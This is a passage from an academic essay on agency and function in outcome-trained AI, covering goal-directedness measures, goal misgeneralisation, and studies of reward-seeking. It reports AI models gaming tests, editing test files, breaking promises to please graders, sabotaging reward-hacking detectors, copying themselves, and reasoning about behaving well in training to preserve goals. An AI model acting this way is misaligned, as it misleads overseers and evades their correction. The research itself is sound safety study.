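The stricter test conflicts with Butlin's view that a policy that learned in the right way is still an agent after engineers freeze it. It also conflicts with Orseau and colleagues' view of AlphaGo's frozen network. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would go on collecting territory, and anyone who predicted its moves by assuming it wants to win would be wrong. So even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to prefer the stricter test, which covers situations that haven't come up yet.

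Of the two positive answers in the table, the one about the training process is more informative. A thermostat and its designers adapt because the designers understand heaters. By that standard, a hammer and its makers also count as an agent, since the makers would change the hammer if nails changed. The training process adapts even if no engineer has noticed that the door leads somewhere else. A developer who closes off one way of earning reward should therefore expect further training to search for another.

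Frozen language models are harder to classify than the frozen program with the door. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions now have different effects. We can tell a language model too. If a user writes that a certain command now erases the server, a good coding model will usually avoid the command, although its weights stay the same. Its policy hasn't changed if "policy" means its whole pattern of responses to every possible prompt, but it has if the word covers only what the model does in this conversation.

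### Agency relative to a frame

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test can be applied only after somebody has chosen which variables to include. If the description of the mouse omits the cheese, reaching the right-hand square will count as something the mouse wants for its own sake.

The choice of variables can also change how many agents a model contains, though not every resulting model is accurate. Some reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that selects actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's estimates and the critic adapts to the rewards. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but they reject a third that treats the critic as the only agent, because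 it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point to agency in general. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for an agent into four: having a boundary, being the source of its actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of that goal. They argue that a system meets each condition only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about how to describe it.

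A system's boundary is the clearest example of a property that depends on how we model the system. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model. Goals depend even more on the model, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees does what it would do if 20 degrees were its aim. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A policy that gives different answers to different inputs adapts in one sense, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same input.

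Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that people can draw several boundaries around a thing, not that all of them are equally good. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that a bacterium makes its own membrane, and that this boundary would exist even if nobody drew it. The argument is more convincing for AI systems, which don't maintain a boundary of their own. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply one either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

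On Cummins's account, a part's function in a system also depends on what the analyst chooses to explain, such as how a factory makes cars. Few people conclude that the workers' functions are imaginary, because whether the explanation is right depends on how the factory works.

Both approaches also have trouble accounting for failure. A part that cannot do its job has no system function to fail at, and a system that always misses its goal soon looks like one with a different goal. If a coding model prints the tests' expected answers once in a thousand tasks, an observer can call this a lapse from its usual aim of writing good software. If it does so whenever it can, the observer will predict it better by assuming it aims to pass tests, and by that description it has not failed. To say that the model ought to have done something else, we need a standard that does not depend on what best predicts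 its behaviour, such as a proper function.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for goals by experiment. The simplest method is to give a model a goal and see how often it succeeds, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using all the relevant abilities it has:

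Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, which it can measure as often as it likes, but with noise. Everitt and colleagues also asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it can measure. They then simulated a model that built towers with measurement errors of that size. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated model's towers average 17, and the real model's average 16.5. The real model's score is its gain over random pairs divided by the simulated model's gain, which is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75.

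Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step towards building something. One wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models are weak by current standards, so the results are limited evidence of how persistent today's models are.

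Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so a score isn't enough to tell whether the model is a tool or an agent in the working sense. A model might score low because earlier training rewarded brief answers and led it to cut its measurements short, which would be a sign of a competing goal. A route planner that always finds the best route it can would get a perfect score without being an agent in that sense.

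In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time. The 300 grids varied in size and ranged from open floors to mazes, and the model ran ten times on each. It chose the best available step 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the position of the goal and not to accidental features of the layout.

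Some grids also contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. 75 per cent of the suboptimal steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

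They then trained a second, smaller network to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This is some evidence that the model was often heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map.

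The evidence has two weaknesses. First, if the model followed its internal map, that map should predict its steps better than the real grid does, but it predicted them slightly worse (82.5 per cent against about 87). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces an imprecise map to one position for the goal and one for the model. The match improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but this also makes any step more likely to count as right. Second, their attempts to change the model's steps by altering its internal activity worked only when they altered every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the map guides the steps.

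Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They note that a mouse with the goal of eating cheese might want this piece or any piece, now or later, with or without olives. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so a hungry mouse can't be told apart from an indifferent one. With two mice, each may be reacting to its guesses about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

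The experiment with the key illustrates their worry. One observer could say that the model wanted to reach the goal and was distracted, and another that it wanted to reach the goal and also liked keys. But experimenters can test many of these distinctions, for example by swapping the cheese for a different piece, or by making the detour to the key longer to see whether the model still takes it. The possible distinctions are endless, but developers need only those that affect what the system will do when something important is at stake.

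### Relative facts and the boundary that matters for safety

Even if the answer depends on where we draw a boundary, it can still be a matter of fact. This is the usual reply to the objection that "tool" would then be only a label for things we have decided not to regard as agents. A passenger asleep on a train, for example, is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both speeds are facts, and the second is the one that matters for the safety of someone standing on the track.

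The comparison with speed is good but imperfect. Physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues don't yet have a precise definition of a frame for agency, let alone a conversion rule. But the comparison does show how to use the word "tool" properly, by stating what the system's boundary encloses. "The coding model is a tool" is incomplete in the same way as "the passenger is moving at 100 kilometres an hour". The claim about the model may be true of the frozen weights and false of the weights together with the scaffold that runs them.

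For safety, the most useful boundary includes everything that can act or adapt without a person deciding that it should. For a coding agent, this means the model, its scaffold, any notes it saves for later, and any training that continues automatically. The people who supervise it belong outside. This boundary is right because supervisors need to know how the system will respond when they correct it. A narrower boundary can leave out part of that response, since saved notes might help the system get around a restriction even if the weights never change. A boundary around the whole company is too wide, because the company will always adapt, if only through its employees.

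Once developers have set the boundary, they can apply Kenton and colleagues' test by blocking a command or fixing a flaw in the tests and seeing whether the system finds another way to the same result. A coding agent that works around a missing piece of software is doing its job, but it is dangerous for a system to work around an obstacle that supervisors put there on purpose. Developers who plan to train the model further need to include the training process in the boundary too, because even if the frozen model keeps trying a blocked shortcut, more training may produce a model that finds a new one.

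These tests can show that a system pursues a result, and roughly which one, but not whose goal that result is. A heat-seeking missile would pass them, yet people judge it only by the purposes of those who fire it.

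## Whose purpose does outcome-based training install?

Engineers decide in advance what a heat-seeking missile will steer towards. The coding model's developers decided only what to reward, and training determined what the model would pursue, so it is less clear whose purpose the model serves.

### Four candidates

The coding model's proper function could be any of these:

- what its designers intended, which is software that does what users ask (a derived proper function, because it comes from the designers' purpose);
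- what the designers set up the reward to measure, which is whether a program passes their tests;
- the effect that in fact led training to reinforce the model's behaviour, which is, strictly speaking, a report from the testing software that every test passed;
- what users keep the model for, which may be saving time.

A working program serves all four candidate purposes. The purposes conflict only when the model can take a shortcut, such as writing a program that prints the expected answers or editing the test file so that any program passes.

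| What the model does | Judged by designers' intention | Judged by what the reward should measure | Judged by the effect that led to reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | Works | Works | Works |
| Prints the expected answers | Malfunctions | Works | Works |
| Edits the tests | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Works |

Under the fourth candidate, the verdict on the two shortcuts depends on the user. A customer who needs working software will count both as failures, but a contractor who gets paid once the tests pass may be content with either.

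Whether a failing system is a broken tool or an agent succeeding at a different goal affects whether a repair will last. Straightening a saw's bent blade stops it from cutting crooked. But if developers close off one of an agent's shortcuts, the agent may look for another, and a more skilled agent is more likely to find one.

Still, functioning correctly isn't enough to make the model an agent. The claim that it has a goal of its own also requires evidence that it adapts, for instance from Kenton and colleagues' test.

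### The frog and the fly

Anyone who defines function by selected effects has to say which effect was selected. A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. Usually these are flies, but the frog will also snap at a thrown pellet. If snapping is for catching flies, it has failed when the frog swallows the pellet, but if it is for catching small, dark, moving things, it has worked.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot distinguish between such descriptions. This objection is called the *indeterminacy problem* for selected effects, and *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) summarises it. Suppose that all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, flying things. Every ancestor that caught a fly then also caught a small, dark, flying thing, so both descriptions fit the frog's history equally well.

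Learning raises the same problem within a single life. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. Two connections in its brain compete, one triggering eating at the sight of red and the other at the sight of blue. Only the first leads to food, so the rat's brain keeps it and loses the other. On the standard reading, the surviving connection is supposed to respond to edible things, and it fails if the rat bites something red that isn't food. On Karen Neander's reading, it is supposed to respond to red things, so it has done its job even in that case. Both sides agree about why the connection survived but disagree about which part of that explanation sets the standard.

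The coding model could be in the frog's position. Suppose none of its training tasks allowed a shortcut, so every program that passed the tests also solved the problem. Its ways of writing code then led to passed tests and solved problems equally often. If a customer's project later lets it print the expected answers, its training history doesn't clearly show whether doing so is a failure.

Now suppose that some training tasks did allow shortcuts and the model found them. Unlike the pellets, which never fed a frog, these shortcuts earned as much reward as programs that solved the problem. Training strengthened both because both passed the tests, even though the shortcuts did not solve the problem. Someone who defines function by selected effects should then accept that a model that prints the expected answers is doing what it is supposed to do.

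Developers can also investigate the causes more directly than biologists can. They can read the code that assigns the reward and repeat the training with different tests, whereas nobody can repeat the evolution of frogs. But they must still choose which link in the chain of causes to count as the behaviour's function. The model writes a program, the program passes the tests, the testing software reports success, the training procedure records a reward of one, and the model's settings change. A frog's snap similarly leads to a fly in the mouth, food in the stomach and eventually more frogs. Every link helps explain why the behaviour persisted, so no further experiment would reveal which one is the function. The choice matters when a model edits the tests, because it can then get the reward without writing a program that passes the original tests.

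### Functions in language models

Philosophers have mostly applied these ideas to language models to ask whether anything inside a model can be *about* the world. A state that represents cats must also be able to misrepresent them, so it needs a standard of correctness, which a function can supply.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for the standard in training. On their account, an arrangement of a model's weights gets its function from its role in minimising the *loss*, the number that measures the model's errors during training. Training keeps arrangements that lower the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that raise fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes make it clear what counts as normal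 and abnormal pursuit of a goal.

If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, the same reasoning should apply to reward, and whatever in the coding model produces rewarded shortcuts has the function of earning reward. But they also observe that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model may predict a physics textbook well because it has learned some physics. So even if every part of a model is there because it lowered the loss, the parts may lower it in very different ways.

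*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the designers' purposes a larger role. It distinguishes a language model's *proximate function*, predicting the next piece of text, from its *ultimate functions*, the broader tasks it is supposed to accomplish by doing so. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several of the model's answers to the same question by standards such as honesty. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Because the reward depends partly on whether an answer fits the facts, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the trained model has the ultimate function of making true statements. A false answer is therefore a failure even if the model often gives false answers.

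This conclusion goes further than the training history supports. Raters can only reward answers that seem true to them, so they reward an unnoticed, fluent mistake as much as a fact. The indeterminacy problem therefore returns, with truth in place of the fly and apparent truth in place of the small, dark thing. The conclusion is most convincing for subjects on which the raters checked the facts, because the truth of those answers helps explain why the raters approved them.

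Coelho Mollo and Millière think users can also give a model functions, though only temporary ones. If a prompt lists several colour names with their numerical codes and then gives a new colour name, the examples set a standard that the model's next answer can meet or miss. The standard stops applying when the conversation ends. This view fits the idea that a model's function depends on what people keep it for, although it implies that a popular model has a great many functions at once.

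Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goal of the people and the system considered together. They suggest that interpreters adopt whichever source would give them the most knowledge, which makes a system's purpose depend partly on what its interpreters want to know.

Their more useful contribution is an example in which a programmer trains a bank's system to predict which borrowers will default on their loans, then retrains it on how much money each mistake costs. The retrained system misjudges more borrowers but makes fewer expensive mistakes. Whether the extra misjudgments count as errors depends on whether the system is for detecting defaults or for detecting costly defaults.

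Eventually the programmer rewards the system simply for the bank's financial health, and nobody can tell what it looks for in an application anymore. Cappelen and Dever consider the answer that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, and reply that a human adviser who said this would be holding something back. The adviser must look for some particular feature of the applications, and looks for it because loans with that feature help the bank. Similarly, "it passes tests" may explain why the coding model has a certain habit without describing the habit.

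### What a game-playing program learned to pursue

Early experiments with small networks showed how much the habit and the explanation can differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and finishes the level by touching a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the program still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

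In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that ignored the coin and picked at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained program probably got most of its coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from failures caused by a badly chosen reward, such as a coding model that gets a high reward for printing the expected answers. The CoinRun program scored low even though its reward was exactly right. Its designers wanted it to reach the coin, the reward was for touching the coin, and training reinforced running to the right because it led to touching the coin. By all three standards, a program that leaves the coin behind has malfunctioned, but to predict its next move, one should assume that it is trying to go right.

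The game's code gave points only for touching the coin. If the coin had been missing, reaching the end of the level would have earned nothing. One could object that the program reached the end just as often as it touched the coin, so its training fits both descriptions, like the frog's history. But it is clear which of the two caused the reward, and the program still learned to do something else.

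To test whether the program had learned to go right or to head for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the critic and the actor, the part that chooses actions, had learned to track different things, neither of which was the coin.

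In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a program earned points by opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the program went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Training had reinforced collecting keys because keys open chests, so the purpose of collecting them was plausibly to open chests, but the program kept collecting keys it didn't need for that purpose.

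A small change in training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the program much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins wherever they were. The designers' intention and the reward stayed the same, but the program trained on a wider range of situations, in which going right was a less reliable way to get the coin.

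### Models that follow the grader

The CoinRun program could learn only about coins, walls and obstacles. A large language model is trained on text about how developers train and score models, so it can learn to follow its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. When the grader rewards what the designers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that does what the designers want, so reward-seeking is difficult to detect.

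Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with another party's. They gave models further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and the other party preferred. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, because a model might simply have imitated that.

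One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and Højmark and colleagues compared them:

Gap = (rate of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double marks when users prefer them)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues needed the two opposing preferences because, in an earlier version that described only one party's preference, models assumed that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

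They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because its training was the least successful of the three.

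Højmark and colleagues then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a reinforcement learning run used to improve its abilities. None had received safety training. From each, they produced 36 further versions, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest stage to the latest against all three other parties. Pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap.

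The growth was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved a promise, but mixed on two of the other main kinds of task.

In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Some versions had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

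| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents. Most of the difference therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This made the model far more honest, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify official reports, produced a similar pattern.

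Some of the models' written reasoning fits these figures. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the measured gaps are better evidence.

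### From what a model follows to what it is for

The study also included two models that had learned to edit test files, the shortcut that counts as success only when judged by the effect that led to reinforcement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them by rewarding accepted solutions to coding problems. Højmark and colleagues compared each with the model it came from, measuring how much the grader's supposed preference changed the way each model built lists in code. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

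The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first of these models had probably learned something more general than a trick. But a model can learn just a trick, and Højmark and colleagues give the example of one that always adds an instruction to skip difficult tests. The selected effect of this habit would be a report of success, but the model might not represent a grader or seek reward. An account based on selected effects would assign both models the same function, although only the first will adapt to a new grader.

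The experiments are therefore good evidence about what these models follow, but weaker evidence about their purpose. A detection dog might learn to watch its handler's face and sit down whenever the handler looks tense. A trainer could discover this by misleading the handler about where the explosives are. That would show what the dog responds to, but the dog's job would still be to find explosives, even though it did the job badly. Someone who thinks that makers decide a system's purpose can likewise say that the late versions of o3 still have the purpose their makers gave them, but serve it badly.

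Someone who defines function by selected effects might take a model's following the grader through arbitrary changes of preference as evidence that training strengthened its behaviour *for* pleasing the grader. The CoinRun program shows that this inference is risky. Training reinforced going right because it led to the coin, yet the program went right even when the coin was elsewhere. To find out what led to reinforcement, researchers have to examine the training as well as the finished model.

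"Seeks reward" may be too specific even as a description of the models' goals. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The second model would have no reason to keep seeking approval once the grader could no longer affect anything it cared about, but an experiment in which a grader is always present cannot reveal this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible.

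The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. Højmark and colleagues see a further danger in treating bad behaviour as a fault to repair. If a model breaks promises out of habit, training it to keep them should help. If it follows its grader, the same training may teach it only that this grader now rewards keeping promises, and it may break them again whenever it expects a different grader.

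## Which kinds of outcome-based training change behaviour?

Developers can reward a model for one correct answer or for the result of a long piece of work on a computer. They can also release several versions of a model and keep the one that does best among customers. All three select by results, but they differ in how much the model's outputs can affect before the result is known.

| Practice | What counts as success | What the outputs can change first |
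|---|---|---|
| Reward for one answer | The right solution to a maths problem | The model's own text |
| Reward for a long task | A working program after many commands | Files, other programs, sometimes websites |
| Selection after release | More use or sales than rival versions | Whatever users do as a result |

### Reward for one right answer

Suppose a model answers a maths problem one word at a time, and a program then checks the final number. In the simplest method, the training procedure changes the model's settings in proportion to:

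(R − b) × [∇ log π(w₁) + ∇ log π(w₂) + … + ∇ log π(wₙ)]

The reward, R, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline, b, is the average reward for attempts at the same problem. π(w₁) is the probability the model gave to the first word it wrote, π(w₂) is the probability it gave to the second word given the first, and so on. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to move the model's settings to make each word more likely. Training therefore makes all the words in an attempt more likely if the attempt did better than average, and less likely if it did worse.

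Suppose the model starts half its answers with "First" and works through the problem, and starts the other half with "The", as in "The answer is 42". Answers that start with "First" are right 70 per cent of the time, and those that start with "The" 40 per cent. The baseline b is halfway between, at 0.55, so R − b is 0.45 for a right answer and −0.55 for a wrong one.

| Opening | From right answers | From wrong answers | Average R − b |
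|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.7 × 0.45 | 0.3 × (−0.55) | +0.15 |
| "The" | 0.4 × 0.45 | 0.6 × (−0.55) | −0.15 |

A single lucky guess can strengthen "The", but over many attempts "First" becomes more common. Training strengthens "First" only because what the model writes next more often leads to a right answer, much as the Q-learning program came to prefer the door because of the chest behind it. If both openings led to right answers 55 per cent of the time, training would on average favour neither.

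Next-word prediction lacks the factor (R − b), the reward minus a baseline. If 80 per cent of the solutions in a textbook start with "The", the model learns to start that way about 80 per cent of the time, even if it would get more answers right by starting with "First". The textbook's writers already knew the answers, so they didn't need to work them out on the page.

The difference doesn't always match the names of the methods. Suppose developers collect the model's own answers, discard the wrong ones and train the model to reproduce the rest. "First" opens about 64 per cent of the answers they keep (0.35 out of 0.55), so the model learns to use it more. This looks like supervised learning because the model copies worked examples, but the developers chose those examples by their results.

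The formula also assigns credit crudely, because it multiplies every word in an answer by the same number. Researchers have proposed more precise methods. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026), for example, describes passing extra credit from later words back to earlier ones, but only to the 20% of words where the model was least certain what to write. These are often the points where an answer could have gone another way.

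Training of this kind can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If the model never started with "First", rewards could not make it more likely to do so. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that models learned in *pretraining*, their initial training on large amounts of text.

Outcome-based training can even amplify habits that make no difference to the reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with simple simulations. Suppose a model solves a problem cheerfully in 60 per cent of attempts, solves it gloomily in 20 per cent, and fails in the rest. Every solution earns a reward of 1 and every failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each solution has an advantage of 0.2. The average push towards each way of answering is its frequency times its advantage, which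 is 0.12 for cheerful solutions and 0.04 for gloomy ones. Cheerful solutions therefore become more common relative to gloomy ones, although cheerfulness has no effect on the reward. For anyone who defines function by selected effects, this is a reason not to assume that every habit a model acquires in training has a function.

### A model's own text as its environment

On Butlin's instrumental view, an agent must have learned to do things for the sake of their later effects. A model trained on single answers seems to meet this condition, because it can use what it has already written. For example, it may learn to write down an intermediate sum so that it can use it a few lines later.

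The same training also fits a description under which the model fails the test. We can treat the whole answer as a single output that the model picks from a vast list. The update stays exactly the same, because the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Described this way, the model produces one output, gets a reward and stops, which is a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines. Butlin thinks that systems that learn only to solve bandit problems are generally not agents.

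The word-by-word description is more accurate than treating the answer as a single action, because a model can find a mistake in the fourth line of its answer and correct it in the fifth. So training on single answers probably meets Butlin's condition, but only just, because the model's environment does nothing except record what it writes. The model learns to manage its own working, but not how a file system or a supervisor will respond to it.

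This limit is less reassuring because companies also use the same model for work other than maths, and a habit it learned on one kind of task may carry over to another. A model that has learned to work out what an answer-checker accepts might also try to work out what a customer will accept.

Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on rewards that a program can check, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a very different model can't show that the original result was wrong, but it suggests that a model can go through this kind of training without becoming a reward-seeker.

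### Reward for the result of a long task

Developers can train a coding agent by giving it a broken program, letting it run commands, and rewarding it if the program works at the end. One attempt may take hundreds of commands. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model for software engineering, describes reinforcement learning methods that let the model learn continuously from long, varied interactions like these.

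The agent now has to discover how its environment responds to its actions. A command might fail because a package is missing, or the agent might not have permission to open a folder. The agent can learn to read the error log before changing anything, which is useful. It can also learn that many restrictions can be bypassed, if bypassing them tends to produce a working program.

Credit is harder to assign in a task with many steps than in a short answer. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, criticise common methods for reducing a whole attempt to a single number before updating the model. If an agent opens a file of passwords that it has no need to read, and then fixes the program, the reward strengthens everything it did, including opening the file. Over many attempts, the effect on opening the file will average out unless reading the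 passwords helps the agent succeed.

Terzolo and colleagues split the reward between subtasks instead. This raised scores by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and by 9.8 points on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid. It made no clear difference on two other kinds of task, where the subtasks varied less. Crediting smaller parts of a task should make training reinforce fewer actions that only happened to accompany success. But it may also reinforce a forbidden shortcut sooner if the shortcut actually contributes to success, unless someone judges the steps themselves, as in proposals for step-by-step supervision.

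Instrumental goals, such as getting more computing power or avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any long task. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for such goals in language models. In one case, a model with the task of making money set about copying itself. The paper compared models that had learned to solve problems by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers, and found more of this behaviour in the first group. However, the models also differed in age, size and training text, and learning from people's ratings is itself a kind of outcome-based training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the type of reward.

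Long tasks may also change how much weight a model gives to what it already knows. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes *consequence knowledge*, the ability to explain what an action would lead to, from *consequence salience*, the degree to which those effects influence the choice of action. A coding agent might correctly explain why nobody should delete a live database, and still delete one after three hours of trying to get past an error. If so, asking a model what it would do is a poor test of its learned behaviour.

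### Cheating that spreads

Changing how one model is trained can separate causes that comparing finished models cannot. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind at Anthropic, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks where the cheats worked.

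The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

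One remedy that worked was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks rewarded the same cheats whether or not the model had permission, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and that this association no longer applied once cheating was allowed.

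This result is a problem for any view that infers what a model has become from the effect its behaviour was selected for. Training strengthened cheating under both sets of instructions because cheating made the tests pass, but only one of the resulting models was inclined to sabotage its developers' research.

### Reasoning about rewards and training

Some models have learned to reason about the training process itself. OpenAI reports that by the end of a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, one experimental model sometimes wrote long passages about how somebody might be testing or scoring it, which the researchers call *metagaming*. The reasoning was so elaborate that they found it hard to say whether the model thought it was being tested. A model could also recognise that a test was about safety but wrongly conclude that it would score well by following every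 instruction, when the test rewarded refusing dangerous ones.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5, occasionally considered how its actions might change later models. For example, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and so make similar actions more likely in future. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. The tests didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to prompt this reasoning.

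Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. It is surprising because reinforcement learning normally adds up reward only within an episode, so an action earns nothing extra for its effects on later versions of the model. Their best guess is that the habit developed during training from reasoning about rewards. In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. But a model with worse goals could reason the same way, and behave well during training so that training would not change those goals.

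A goal that survived this way would persist partly because of what it made the model do. By Wright's formula, preserving itself would then be one of the goal's functions. If the goal outlasted competing tendencies in the same network, this conclusion would be easier to accept than the same one about Boorse's leaking hose, because Garson counts such survival as selection. A goal that must influence behaviour to last also comes closer to maintaining itself than the stored weights do. None of this shows that GLM-5.3 has such a goal, and the transcripts are better evidence of what it can think about than of what determines its actions.

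### Why variety can help or harm

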